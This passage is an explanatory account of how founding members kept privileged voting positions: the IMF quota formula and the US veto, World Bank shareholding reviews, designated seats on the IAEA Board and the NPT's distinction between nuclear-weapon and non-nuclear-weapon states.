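Later formulas also started from existing quotas. When the IMF revised the formula in 1962–63, it halved the main weights to bring the calculated total closer to the actual total, and it added four formulas that gave more weight to trade, to help small commodity exporters. In 2001 the staff tested new formulas by first choosing weights that reproduced the actual quotas of broad groups of countries. They called this a neutral assumption, but it was neutral only if the standard was the existing distribution, which had started with White's list.

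### Judging the formula, and replacing it

Mirakhor and Zaidi judge the formula by the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth or position. In the IMF's case, each country would have a trustee who did not know its size, income or level of development, and the trustees would choose the voting rules. White instead knew which countries he wanted on top and looked for a rule that would put them there. Robert Nozick, who disagreed with Rawls, held that any distribution is just if it came about through just steps. Mirakhor and Zaidi think the formula fails this test too, because one official simply decided the numbers.

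The Rawlsian test is a stronger objection to the procedure than to the result. A trustee who did not know whether his country would lend or borrow might still accept weighted votes, because without them there might be nothing to borrow. Lister thought it inconceivable that legislatures would provide the money unless their countries' share of the votes was close to their share of the contributions. Mirakhor and Zaidi do not ask for equal votes either. They want the flat votes that every member receives to regain at least their original share, about 11 percent of the total, and more say for countries with large populations. Both worked in the office that represented Iran, Pakistan, Ghana and four other members on the Fund's board, so they were also arguing for the countries they worked for.

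In *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Buira finds it remarkable that the Fund kept using the original formula, with some adjustments, after its history became known. In 1999, Belgium's quota was 52 percent larger than Brazil's, although Brazil's economy was about three times as large as Belgium's at market exchange rates and four times as large at purchasing power parity.

A simpler formula would not necessarily help poorer countries. In 1999 the Fund asked eight outside experts, led by the Harvard economist Richard Cooper, to review the method. They proposed a single formula based on GDP, which had the larger weight, and the variability of a country's external receipts and long-term capital flows. This formula had the economic rationale that Mikesell's lacked, but an IMF paper of 2005 reports that it would have concentrated quotas even more among the largest industrial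 countries, and that the staff expected most members to find the results unacceptable. Rapkin and Strand found that developing countries as a group had more votes than the Fund's own variables would justify, although many East Asian countries had far fewer.

Vijay Kelkar, a former member of the Fund's board, proposed giving more weight to population and to the equality of states, which would spread votes more evenly. Rapkin and Strand doubt that any new formula would be enough. They recommend a double majority, in which a decision would need most member states as well as most of the weighted votes. Small countries could then block a decision together under any quota formula.

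## How has the United States kept a blocking vote in the IMF and World Bank?

The quotas set in 1944 gave the United States enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block any major decision alone. Its share has since fallen by more than two fifths, but it still has that power. One reason is that members raised the threshold for major decisions from 80 to 85 percent, first in the Fund and later in the World Bank. The other is that the rules of both institutions make it hard to shift votes between members.

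### How members get their votes

An IMF member still gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, but the unit is now the special drawing right (SDR), not the dollar. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, and its value follows a basket of major currencies. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes. The quota accounts for 3,007 of these, so the other 1,452, about a third, are basic votes. They raise Ethiopia's share of votes to 0.09 percent, compared with its 0.06 percent share of quotas. The United States also gets 1,452 basic votes, less than 0.2 percent of its total of more than 830,000.

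Basic votes were a compromise at Bretton Woods between delegates who wanted equal votes for every state and delegates who wanted votes to follow economic size. They began at 11.3 percent of all votes, according to Colodenco and colleagues, and rose to about 16 percent in the late 1950s as new members joined, each adding 250. Their share then fell to about 2 percent because every general quota increase created new votes while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. In 2008 the governors approved an amendment, effective March 2011, that roughly tripled basic votes. It also fixed their ratio to the total, as the IMF explained at the time, so that later quota increases could not reduce their share again.

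Some reformers want to restore basic votes to their original share of about 11 percent of the total. The United States would keep its veto, because with 17.43 percent of quotas it would hold about 15.5 percent of the votes if basic votes made up 11.3 percent. It would fall below 15 percent and lose its veto only if basic votes passed roughly 14.4 percent. If basic votes returned to their late-1950s share, it would have about 14.7 percent of the votes.

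The World Bank allocates votes in much the same way, but uses shares in its capital instead of quotas. In the 2008 reform, members roughly doubled basic votes and fixed them at 5.55 percent of the total.

### From 80 percent to 85

The Fund's original Articles of Agreement required four fifths of the total voting power to change quotas. An amendment needed three fifths of the members, holding four fifths of the votes. Any member with more than 20 percent of the votes could therefore block either. Under the quotas agreed at Bretton Woods, the United States had 28 percent of the votes, or about 32 percent excluding the votes of the Soviet Union, which never joined.

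| Date | US share of IMF votes | Share needed to block a general change in quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 1944, all listed countries | 28% | More than 20% |
| 1944 list without the Soviet Union | About 32% | More than 20% |
| 1969, First Amendment | About 22% | More than 15% |
| 1978, Second Amendment | Just under 20% | More than 15% |
| Before the reforms of 2006 | 17.02% | More than 15% |
| April 2017 | 16.53% | More than 15% |
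| December 2025 | 16.49% | More than 15% |

The pre-2006 figure comes from an IMF table (2010), and the 2017 figure from the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

European governments, not the United States, wanted the first increase in the voting threshold. In the late 1960s, members were negotiating the creation of the SDR, a new reserve asset that the Fund would issue to them. The six countries of the European Economic Community wanted to be able to stop the Fund from issuing too much. Together they held between 15 and 20 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision that required 85 percent but not one that required 80. The First Amendment, which took effect on 28 July 1969, required 85 percent for issuing SDRs and for quota changes that came out of a general review. Other quota changes still needed only 80 percent. The United States had about 22 percent and could block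 decisions under either rule.

The second increase in the required majority did protect the United States. In 1976 the governors agreed to a general increase in quotas that would double the combined share of the main oil exporters. This would reduce the industrial countries' share and bring the American share of the votes just below 20 percent. Amendments to the Articles still needed only 80 percent, so the United States was about to lose its veto over them. The Second Amendment, in force from 1 April 1978, raised that threshold to 85 percent and extended the 85 percent rule to every change in quotas.

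The United States could not have made this change alone, since it required the support of three fifths of the members with 80 percent of the votes. The quota increase that diluted the American share also needed American consent, because the United States still had more than 20 percent of the votes when the members negotiated it. The oil exporters gained votes through the increase, and the United States kept its veto.

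The World Bank made the same change a decade later. Japan was buying more of its shares, and American voting power was slipping below 20 percent. An amendment that took effect on 16 February 1989 raised the majority needed to change the Bank's Articles from 80 to 85 percent.

The United States can veto fewer decisions in the Bank than in the Fund. A capital increase at the Bank needs only three quarters of the votes, so a member must hold more than 25 percent to block one alone. The United States held that much in the early years but has about 16 percent now. It can still block changes to the Bank's constitution alone, but it needs other members' votes to block a capital increase.

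### Why votes are hard to move

Under the Fund's Articles, a member's quota cannot change without its consent. The rule applies to increases as well as cuts, and in late 2025 two members had still not consented to increases that the governors approved in 2010. Since few governments will volunteer for a cut, members redistribute votes only when total quotas rise, by giving some countries a larger share of the increase than others. A country's share of votes can therefore fall without a cut to its quota.

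Members can divide new quotas in three ways. They can give everyone the same percentage increase, which leaves all shares unchanged, allocate according to the quota formula, or give particular countries an extra amount. Colodenco and colleagues report that equal percentage increases have made up about 70 percent of all quota growth on average, so most of the Fund's expansion has preserved members' existing shares.

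The formula that members adopted in 2008 replaced the descendants of the one Raymond Mikesell devised for the US Treasury in 1943. It has four variables, each expressed as a country's share of the world total:

Calculated share = (0.50 GDP + 0.30 openness + 0.15 variability + 0.05 reserves)^0.95

GDP is a blend weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs. The exponent of 0.95 slightly shrinks large shares and enlarges small ones, and the Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100.

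The formula only guides the negotiators. It gives China 14.61 percent of quotas (the actual share is 6.40 percent) and the United States 14.78 percent (the actual share is 17.43 percent). The American figure is low because the United States accounts for about a fifth of the blended GDP measure but a smaller share of cross-border payments. Steil and Walker calculated in *GDP-Based IMF Would Boost China's Voice . . . and America's* that if votes depended on GDP alone, China would gain eight percentage points and the United States would be the second-largest gainer. The United States therefore appears overrepresented only because the formula counts openness, a measure that Colodenco and colleagues criticise for counting cross-border flows twice and favouring rich countries.

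Applying the present formula strictly would not help most poor countries. Emerging and developing economies would gain about 8 points as a group, but the group excluding China would lose a quarter of a point. Latin America and the Caribbean would lose 1.5 points, and 41 of the 48 poorest members would lose share or stay where they are. Colodenco and colleagues instead propose raising the weight of GDP to 85 percent, measuring more of it at purchasing power parity, and giving the poorest countries extra protection.

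In the World Bank, the shareholders' pre-emptive right makes it hard to dilute the American stake. If the Bank had 100 shares, 16 of them American and 6 Chinese, and sold 20 new ones to China, China would own 26 of 120, or 21.7 percent. The American stake would drop to 13.3 percent, too little to block an amendment. But the Articles entitle the United States to buy 16 percent of the new issue, or 3.2 shares, and every other shareholder to buy its own proportion. If all of them do so, nobody's stake changes. China's stake can grow only if others agree to buy less than their proportion, so the Bank's members settle in advance which of them will do that.

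The right protects a government's share only if the government is willing to pay for new shares. This partly explains why the American share of the Bank could fall so far from its initial level of about a third.

### The 2010 package and the wait for Congress

The first adjustments were small. At a 2006 meeting in Singapore, the IMF's governors gave extra quotas to China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey. China's voting share rose from 2.9 to 3.6 percent, and the American share fell from 17 to 16.7 percent. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation, called this a very slight change after twelve years of effort. The 2008 reform raised basic votes and gave larger quotas to 54 countries.

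The governors approved a larger package in December 2010. It doubled total quotas from 238.5 billion SDRs to 477 billion and moved votes towards emerging economies. Once the package was in force, the IMF noted that Brazil, China, India and Russia were all among its ten largest members. The US share of votes would fall to 16.48 percent, still above the blocking line.

The package included an amendment to the Articles requiring that all directors on the Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, be elected. Previously, the largest members could appoint their own directors, while other countries had to combine in groups to elect one. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris 1990) lists six appointing members: France, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The amendment removed this formal privilege, but the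 biggest of these members lost little, since each had enough votes to elect a director by itself.

The amendment needed the acceptance of 113 members with 85 percent of the votes. In the spring of 2014, the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) noted that American approval was essential because the United States held 16.75 percent of the votes. It also noted that the United States had not yet approved the amendment. The administration had negotiated and supported the package, but Congress had to authorise it. Ranck and Smith's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to the five years the two branches took to agree on terms.

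Meanwhile the Fund kept extending the deadline for consents. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015), dated 17 December, proposed another six months. Congress approved the package the next day as part of a budget act, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016. By then 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

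The United States had held up for five years a reform that its own government had negotiated and that kept its veto intact. A change in quotas needs American consent, which requires a vote in Congress, so legislators can stop the Fund's reforms without the administration deciding to use the veto.

China reached 6.09 percent of the votes and Japan 6.16 percent. In April 2017, Japan led China by 3,376 votes out of about five million.

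### The sixteenth review

The governors concluded the next successful review in December 2023. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) provided for a 50 percent increase in total quotas, from 476.4 billion SDRs to about 715 billion. Every member would get the same percentage increase, so no shares would change. Colodenco and colleagues call this unprecedented in recent history. The Fund would gain little extra money to lend, because it would also reduce the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of standing credit lines from 40 members and central banks.

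The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented. The IMF (2025) counted 109 consents at the end of April 2025, representing 70.22 percent of quotas. By 29 October there were 132, but the 23 new ones came mostly from small members and added about 2.6 points, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, India and Russia had all consented, but the United States had not. Even if every other member consented, the total would be 82.57 percent, too little for the increase to take effect. The reduction in credit lines faced the same obstacle, because it needed 90 percent and the two participants that had not agreed, one of them the United States, held 16.10 percent.

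Ranck and Smith, who work for the Bretton Woods Committee, recommended the quota increase to American readers partly because it preserves the US veto and gives no other country more power. They also wrote that it would cost the budget little, since the Treasury treats the quota as an interest-bearing reserve asset. The Congressional Budget Office and the White House's budget office measure the cost differently, which could complicate approval.

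The Executive Board has extended each deadline. In May 2026 it moved the date to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A month before that date, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He added that the Fund had enough resources, which suggests that Washington saw no emergency.

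The governors could have moved votes towards China in 2023 without ending the American veto. The figures below show roughly what would have happened if they had allocated the whole increase by the formula, using the calculated shares the Fund published in 2024.

| | Present share of quotas | Share under the formula | Share if the 50% increase had followed the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 14.78% | About 16.5% |
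| China | 6.40% | 14.61% | About 9.1% |
| Japan | 6.47% | 4.34% | About 5.8% |

Counting basic votes, the American share would have been about 15.7 percent, still enough to block, so protecting the veto cannot by itself explain why the governors changed nothing. But a second increase on the same lines would have brought the United States close to 15 percent, and a government thinking ahead to the next review may prefer to avoid the first increase. Japan and several European countries would also have lost share.

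### The Diriyah principles

When they closed the sixteenth review, members asked the Executive Board to work out possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025 they scaled back this goal in the Diriyah Declaration, which called for progress in stages, starting with general principles. The IMF completed these principles in April 2026.

The eight Diriyah Guiding Principles call for gradually narrowing the gaps in representation and protecting the poorest members' quota shares, but they set no numbers or dates for shifting votes. They use the 2025 Executive Board as the baseline for any change in its size or composition. According to the preamble, members disagree about whether the 2008 quota formula still meets its own standards, and they have agreed to develop a new one. Under the last principle, all members should carry out completed reviews "in a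 timely manner", which in 2026 applied chiefly to the United States.

Finance ministers endorsed the principles on 17 April 2026 through the International Monetary and Financial Committee, which advises the Fund's governors. They also looked forward to the remaining consents "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). In October, Bessent backed a realignment that reflects members' relative positions in the world economy, under a new formula. But he also wanted future reviews to depend on whether the Fund needs more money. Voting shares move only when quotas grow, so they would stay the same if a review found that the Fund had enough.

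### Shareholding reviews at the World Bank

Since the Bretton Woods conference, the Bank's members have repeatedly affirmed that shares and votes should reflect each country's weight in the world economy. Vestergaard and Wade point out that the Bank's Articles do not include this principle. Countries can therefore appeal to it but cannot legally enforce it.

A first phase of reform in 2008 increased basic votes and added a board seat for sub-Saharan Africa. A second, in the spring of 2010, moved 3.13 points of voting power to what the Bank calls developing and transition countries. Together the two phases raised this group's share of the vote from 42.60 to 47.19 percent. China's share rose from 2.77 to 4.42 percent in the second phase, overtaking those of Germany, France and Britain, and the United States ended up with 15.85 percent. The Bank's category includes some rich countries, however.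 The share of low- and middle-income countries alone rose from 34.67 to 38.38 percent.

The governors also promised a review every five years. The 2015 review led to a new formula that gives 80 percent of the weight to GDP and 20 percent to contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The formula guided the 2018 capital increase, in which governments agreed to pay 7.5 billion dollars into the Bank's main lending arm. China's shareholding was to rise from 4.68 to 6.01 percent, and the American shareholding was to fall from 16.89 to 16.77 percent. The next review, in 2020, led to no realignment of shareholdings, and another was under way in 2025.

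China has gained more share in these reviews than any other country, and the American share has hardly changed since 2010. Most of China's gains have come from the shares of Japan and Europe, which limited their purchases when new shares went on sale.

### Votes against output

The votes of the Fund's three largest members compare with their output as follows.

| | Share of IMF votes | Share of world output at market exchange rates | Share of world output at purchasing power parity |
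|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | About 26% | About 15% |
| China | 6.08% | 17.7% | Over 18% |
| Japan | 6.14% | Just under 4% | 3.5% |

China has about a third of the votes that its output would suggest, whether output is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. Japan has well over one and a half times as many as its output would suggest on either measure. The United States has too few votes for its output at market rates and slightly too many at purchasing power parity. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) use market rates in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* and find the United States underrepresented in both institutions, though far less than China. They also find that low-income and lower-middle-income countries as a group have more votes than their output would suggest.

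Like China now, Japan once had a voting rank in the Fund that lagged behind its economy. It had one of the world's largest economies by the late 1960s but reached second place in the voting order only around 1990, when Gianaris listed its rise among the pressures on the system. A rising power can therefore move up, after a delay of decades, if its share stays below 15 percent. China's calculated share of 14.61 percent is close to that limit, which no earlier challenger approached.

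### Who heads the Fund and the Bank

The custom that a European heads the Fund and an American heads the Bank dates from 1946, when many people expected Harry Dexter White to lead the Fund. The Truman administration wanted an American at the Bank, which would have to sell its bonds on Wall Street, and thought it would be improper for Americans to run both. Camille Gutt, a Belgian, became head of the Fund, and Europeans have led it ever since. The Fund's second-ranking official has usually been an American.

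The IMF's Executive Board can choose the Managing Director by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States has no formal veto. In 2000 the United States nevertheless rejected Germany's first candidate, Caio Koch-Weser, and the Europeans put forward another German, Horst Köhler. The first real contest for the World Bank presidency came in 2012, when candidates from Nigeria and Colombia stood against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, and the Board chose Kim. Ajay Banga was unopposed for the Bank presidency in 2023, as was Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian, for Managing Director of the Fund in 2024.

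By a rough calculation from their quotas, the United States, the euro area, Britain, Japan and Canada together hold just over half of the Fund's votes, enough to win a majority vote if they vote as a bloc. The bloc is a little looser than the total implies, because some smaller European countries share a director with non-European ones. Still, the custom depends on the same distribution of votes that the 85 percent rule protects, and a large enough shift in quotas would put it at risk.

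Colodenco and colleagues want members to end what they call the "gentlemen's agreement" and choose leaders on merit. The Diriyah principles already call for an open, merit-based selection, but members could follow them and still elect a European every time, because they do not call for any government to change its vote.

### Creditors and borrowers

Gianaris argues that the Fund and the Bank could not work efficiently without weighted voting. The United States initially supplied about a third of the finances of both, and governments that contribute money want a say in where it goes. If borrowers could outvote lenders, they could approve loans to themselves on easy terms, and the lenders would stop contributing. The Bank also has to borrow on private markets, where investors rely on the pledges of its rich members. Gianaris notes that its founders set up separate arms for riskier and cheaper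 lending because the Bank could not lend to the poorest countries without hurting its credit.

Borrowing countries reply that people living under the Fund's conditions have little influence over them. Advanced economies have 15 percent of the world's population but most of the votes, and Germany's quota matches that of all of Africa, according to Colodenco and colleagues. The Group of 24, a coalition of emerging and developing countries, warned in 2024 that such underrepresentation undermines the Fund's legitimacy and credibility. Borrowers can add that lenders give up less than the word "contribution" suggests, since a quota earns interest and counts toward a country's reserves.

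The creditors have the stronger argument about weighted votes on loans, since a fund whose borrowers controlled the lending would probably be small. But the American veto applies to quotas and amendments, which determine who may become a large creditor, and not to loans, which pass by simple majority. A country that wants to put in more money and take on more risk cannot gain votes by doing so unless members holding 85 percent of the votes agree.

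China already lends to the Fund without gaining votes. Its central bank has provided a credit line of 15.56 billion SDRs under a bilateral agreement, nearly 11 percent of all such lending, and China provides 8.70 percent of the New Arrangements to Borrow. Japan provides 18.39 percent of those arrangements, also without gaining votes. China would need the consent of the United States to turn its loans into quota.

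## How did technological lead become a reserved seat in the IAEA and a legal status in the NPT?

The founders' advantage in the IMF and the World Bank came from money, but in nuclear affairs it came from technology. The IAEA's sitting Board reserves seats on the next Board for the members it judges most advanced in atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead defines its privileged class by a fixed date, so no body has to judge who qualifies. India has held a reserved seat on the IAEA Board since 1957, but it could join the NPT only as a state without nuclear weapons.

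### Twelve states draft a statute

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. The United States drafted a statute with seven other governments, showed it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and then sent it to 84 states, 40 of which commented. Twelve states met in Washington from February 1956 to settle the text. According to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history based on the agency's archives, they were Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

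The draft proposed a board of sixteen. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to other principal producers and contributors of material. The full membership would elect only the remaining six. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt thought that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, answered that there would be no agency without the producers, who therefore deserved seats as of right.

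India made the harshest criticism. Its delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries would probably dominate the Board, producing "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced". But India was also the first to suggest dividing the world into eight areas, including South Asia. The final text reserved a seat for the most advanced member in any area that the leading five did not already represent, which in South Asia was India.

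Eighty-six states discussed the draft in New York in September and October 1956. A South African delegate later recalled that the twelve had agreed to defend their compromise against any changes. Liberia failed to win separate areas for Africa and the Middle East. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria failed to secure a guarantee of two elected seats for the combined area, on a tied vote according to the same delegate. The Philippines wanted the conference to elect three of the members that the draft let the Board designate, but did not press for a vote because it did not want to delay the agency. Many governments had commented on the 1955 draft, but once the twelve had agreed on the Board's composition, the full conference did not change it.

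### The first Board

The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957, and the first Board was complete that October.

| How the member obtained its seat | Members in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Among the five most advanced in atomic energy | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in an area without one of the five | Brazil (Latin America), South Africa (Africa and the Middle East), India (South Asia), Australia (South East Asia and the Pacific), Japan (Far East) |
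| Producer of source materials, mainly uranium | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| Elected to represent an area | Argentina, Italy, Romania, Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Korea |
| Elected to a "floating" seat, open to any area | Guatemala, Peru, Turkey |

Eleven of the twelve drafters received seats without election. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four producers the Statute named as eligible for the two source-material seats, which rotated every year. Japan was the only one of the ten "most advanced" members that had not helped write the rule.

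This overlap does not prove that the drafters rigged the criterion. The United States had good reason to invite countries with reactors or uranium, and they would have scored well on any honest measure of advancement. But nobody outside the group tested how advanced they were.

### Who judges advancement?

The Statute does not define advancement. After several amendments, the version the IAEA publishes gives the Board 13 designated and 22 elected members. The designated members are the ten most advanced and three from areas that none of the ten represents. Of the elected seats, Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Pacific and the Far East one each. The other two are not tied to a single area.

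Every Board member has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority, so a designated seat carries no veto. The seat is valuable because its holder is always on the Board, while an elected member may wait a long time to return. Pakistan pointed out in 1977 that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms, against less than six in the other areas. The United States had acknowledged in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

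*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a reference guide from the American non-profit NTI, lists the whole Board for 2023–24 and the 22 states that had won elections in 2022 and 2023. The remaining states are the designated members, and the next table compares them with the "most advanced" members of 1957 and 1973.

| Area | 1957 | 1973 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
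| Western Europe | France, United Kingdom | France, Italy, United Kingdom, West Germany | Finland, France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Russia |
| Latin America | Brazil | Brazil | Argentina |
| Africa (with the Middle East in 1957) | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa |
| South Asia (with the Middle East since 1973) | India | India | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Australia | Australia |
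| Far East | Japan | Japan | China, Japan |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** | **13** |

Nine of the ten members designated in 1957 held designated seats again in 2023, counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union. The tenth, Brazil, still sat on the Board as an elected member. Brazil and Argentina have exchanged the designated Latin American seat, and in 1957, 1963, 1973 and 2023 whichever of them did not hold it had an elected seat. Brazil won an elected seat again in September 2026, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

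Some newcomers have still gained seats under this criterion. West Germany and Italy gained designated seats when members enlarged the Board from 25 to 34 in 1973. Italy had sponsored an early version of that plan. When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board recommended a tenth "most advanced" seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took the seat that year, although the amendment did not take effect until 1990. Because the seat was new, no sitting member had to leave. African and Asian states had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen that subject so soon after the Board had agreed to add a seat for China.

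South Africa is the clearest case of a designated member losing its place. In 1977 the Board chose Egypt instead because of apartheid, although South Africa was a major uranium producer and was developing its own enrichment technology. South Africa regained the seat after apartheid ended. The Board can thus use its judgment of "advancement" to exclude a state for political reasons when a majority wants to.

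No such majority has removed Russia since it invaded Ukraine. When the Board designated members for 2026–27, the European Union called it unacceptable that a designated member was violating another member's sovereignty, according to EEAS (2026), the EU's diplomatic service. But the EU acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI of the Statute, whose only criterion is technology.

South Korea and Ukraine both run large nuclear power programmes, yet neither had a designated seat in 2023–24. In 1995, five delegations suggested adding two "most advanced" seats, with an informal understanding that these would go to South Korea and Ukraine, but the proposal did not win enough support. South Korea has instead relied on elections, which it won in 2021 and 2023. It could serve twice in a row because the Statute's ban on immediate re-election does not cover the two floating seats.

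### Indicators without weights

In the 1990s members tried to establish what "most advanced" meant. By then the Board designated members in alphabetical order, without saying which were among the world's leaders and which represented an area. IAEA's *Revision of Article VI as a Whole* (1994) records that the Board asked a working group whether this practice complied with the Statute. Chile complained that the criteria were vague and lacked transparency. The consultations ended without agreement, and IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reports that the members found the alphabetical practice satisfactory "at least for the time being".

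A group of experts then drew up a detailed list of indicators, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces. It covers reactors, uranium and fuel production, safety, research, uses in medicine and farming, and contributions to international work. Some indicators are numbers, such as generating capacity. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an independent safety regulator. A few, including "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", would be hard to measure. The experts disagreed about whether to count money paid to the agency or membership of the NPT. Counting NPT membership would have put India, a designated member outside the treaty, at a disadvantage.

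The list had fair support, but the experts could not agree on how much weight to give each indicator. The weights would have decided the ranking, as they did for IMF quotas in 1944. The list includes both total nuclear generating capacity and capacity per person. China has more than ten times Finland's total, but Finland has far more per person. The Board's chairman argued that agreement on weights was unnecessary, and perhaps impossible, and proposed using the list as guidelines. That proposal was part of a package that failed.

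Dissatisfied IMF members can cite the quota formula. China, for example, can show that its calculated quota is more than twice its actual one. The IAEA has no official ranking, so a member that believes it has overtaken one of the ten can only try to persuade the Board, where more than a third of the members hold designated seats themselves.

### The amendment that never took effect

The Board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership. It included 23 of about 60 members (38 percent) in 1957, 34 of 103 (33 percent) in 1973, and 35 of about 180 (19 percent) today.

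African states had trouble getting seats on the Board from the beginning. In 1961 the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, adopted an amendment adding two elected seats so that Africa and the Middle East would have three, but then failed to elect an African state. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without votes, which some members called "second-class membership".

| Year adopted | Change in the size of the Board | Took effect |
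|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 23 to 25 | 1963 |
| 1970 | 25 to 34 | 1973 |
| 1984 | 34 to 35 (China) | 1990, though China took its seat in 1984 |
| 1999 | 35 to 43 | Not yet |

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members but 15 percent of the Board's seats. The United States answered that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. By 1981 it argued that the Board, already among the largest of its kind in the UN system, did not need to grow. It later added that a larger board would find it harder to reach consensus and might start to behave like a legislature. These are reasonable concerns for a body that supervises inspections, but members that already had permanent places lost nothing by accepting them. Argentina, which shares the Latin American designated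 seat with Brazil, also opposed enlargement in 1994.

Mayhew quotes a franker explanation from Belgium, which said in 1985 that no revision had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", a group large enough to stop a decision that needs two thirds of the votes, such as the budget.

Japan finally proposed a plan that most members could accept, but it required every member to belong to one of the eight areas, which raised the question of where to put Israel. The Arab members said in 1998 that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia's compromise made the list of areas very hard to adopt and even harder to change. The General Conference adopted the amendment on 1 October 1999.

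The amendment would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25, increasing the designated share of the Board from 37 to 42 percent. The reform was meant to make the Board more representative, but it would extend the founders' privilege to more states.

The amendment can take effect only if two conditions are met. First, two thirds of all members must accept it. Mayhew counts 60 acceptances by 2017 and 68 by July 2025. The target rises as states join the agency, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. Recently the amendment has gained about one acceptance a year, while the target has risen slightly faster. Those 68 acceptances would have been one too few even in 1973, when the agency had 103 members.

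The second condition is that the Board adopt a list assigning every member to an area, and that the General Conference confirm it, each by 90 percent of those present and voting. Four votes can defeat the list if all 35 Board members vote, and sixteen can if 150 states vote in the General Conference. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed, some told him that a draft would be too sensitive to contemplate, and others that several existed.

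No state had a veto over the amendment. The designated members could not have blocked it by themselves, since only 120 acceptances were needed and about 167 other states were free to accept. Mayhew finds that developed countries have generally resisted or slowed enlargement. But more than a hundred members have not accepted the amendment, including many that would have a better chance of a seat under it. Because the threshold counts all members, never ratifying has the same effect as refusing. Some critics have also lost interest in the amendment. Iran, which attacks the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", wants a more thorough redesign.

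### States with no area

Some members belong to no area and so cannot stand for election. The agency's staff do not assign states to areas, and no group has to admit an applicant. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 states without an area, and the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible.

Kazakhstan had by then been trying to join a regional group for about thirty years. The chairman's draft list of 1997 had placed it in the Middle East and South Asia, and a later paper by sympathetic states placed it in Eastern Europe. In September 2025 Kazakhstan announced that it would run for the Far East's seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless anyone objected by November. The Philippines kept its turn, and IAEA (2025) lists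 it among that year's eleven newly elected members.

Twelve states still belonged to no area in September 2026. Most of them had not accepted the 1999 amendment, which would require each of them to be placed in an area. Their exclusion was an unplanned result of the founders' decision to divide the elected seats by area without saying who would assign states to areas.

### Two classes of state in the NPT

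In 1969, Pakistan proposed that if the IAEA Board must have permanent members, they should be the nuclear-weapon states alone. The proposal found little support, but "nuclear-weapon states" was a new category that came from the NPT, which had opened for signature in 1968.

The treaty rests on an exchange of promises. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring their weapons or helping other states to make them, and Article II bars all other parties from receiving, making or acquiring them. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, a provision many non-nuclear-weapon states had insisted on, and calls for cooperation in developing it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

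These promises differ in strength. Article II applies from the day a state joins, and IAEA inspectors check compliance. Article VI requires negotiation but sets no deadline for disarmament, and no inspectors check compliance with it.

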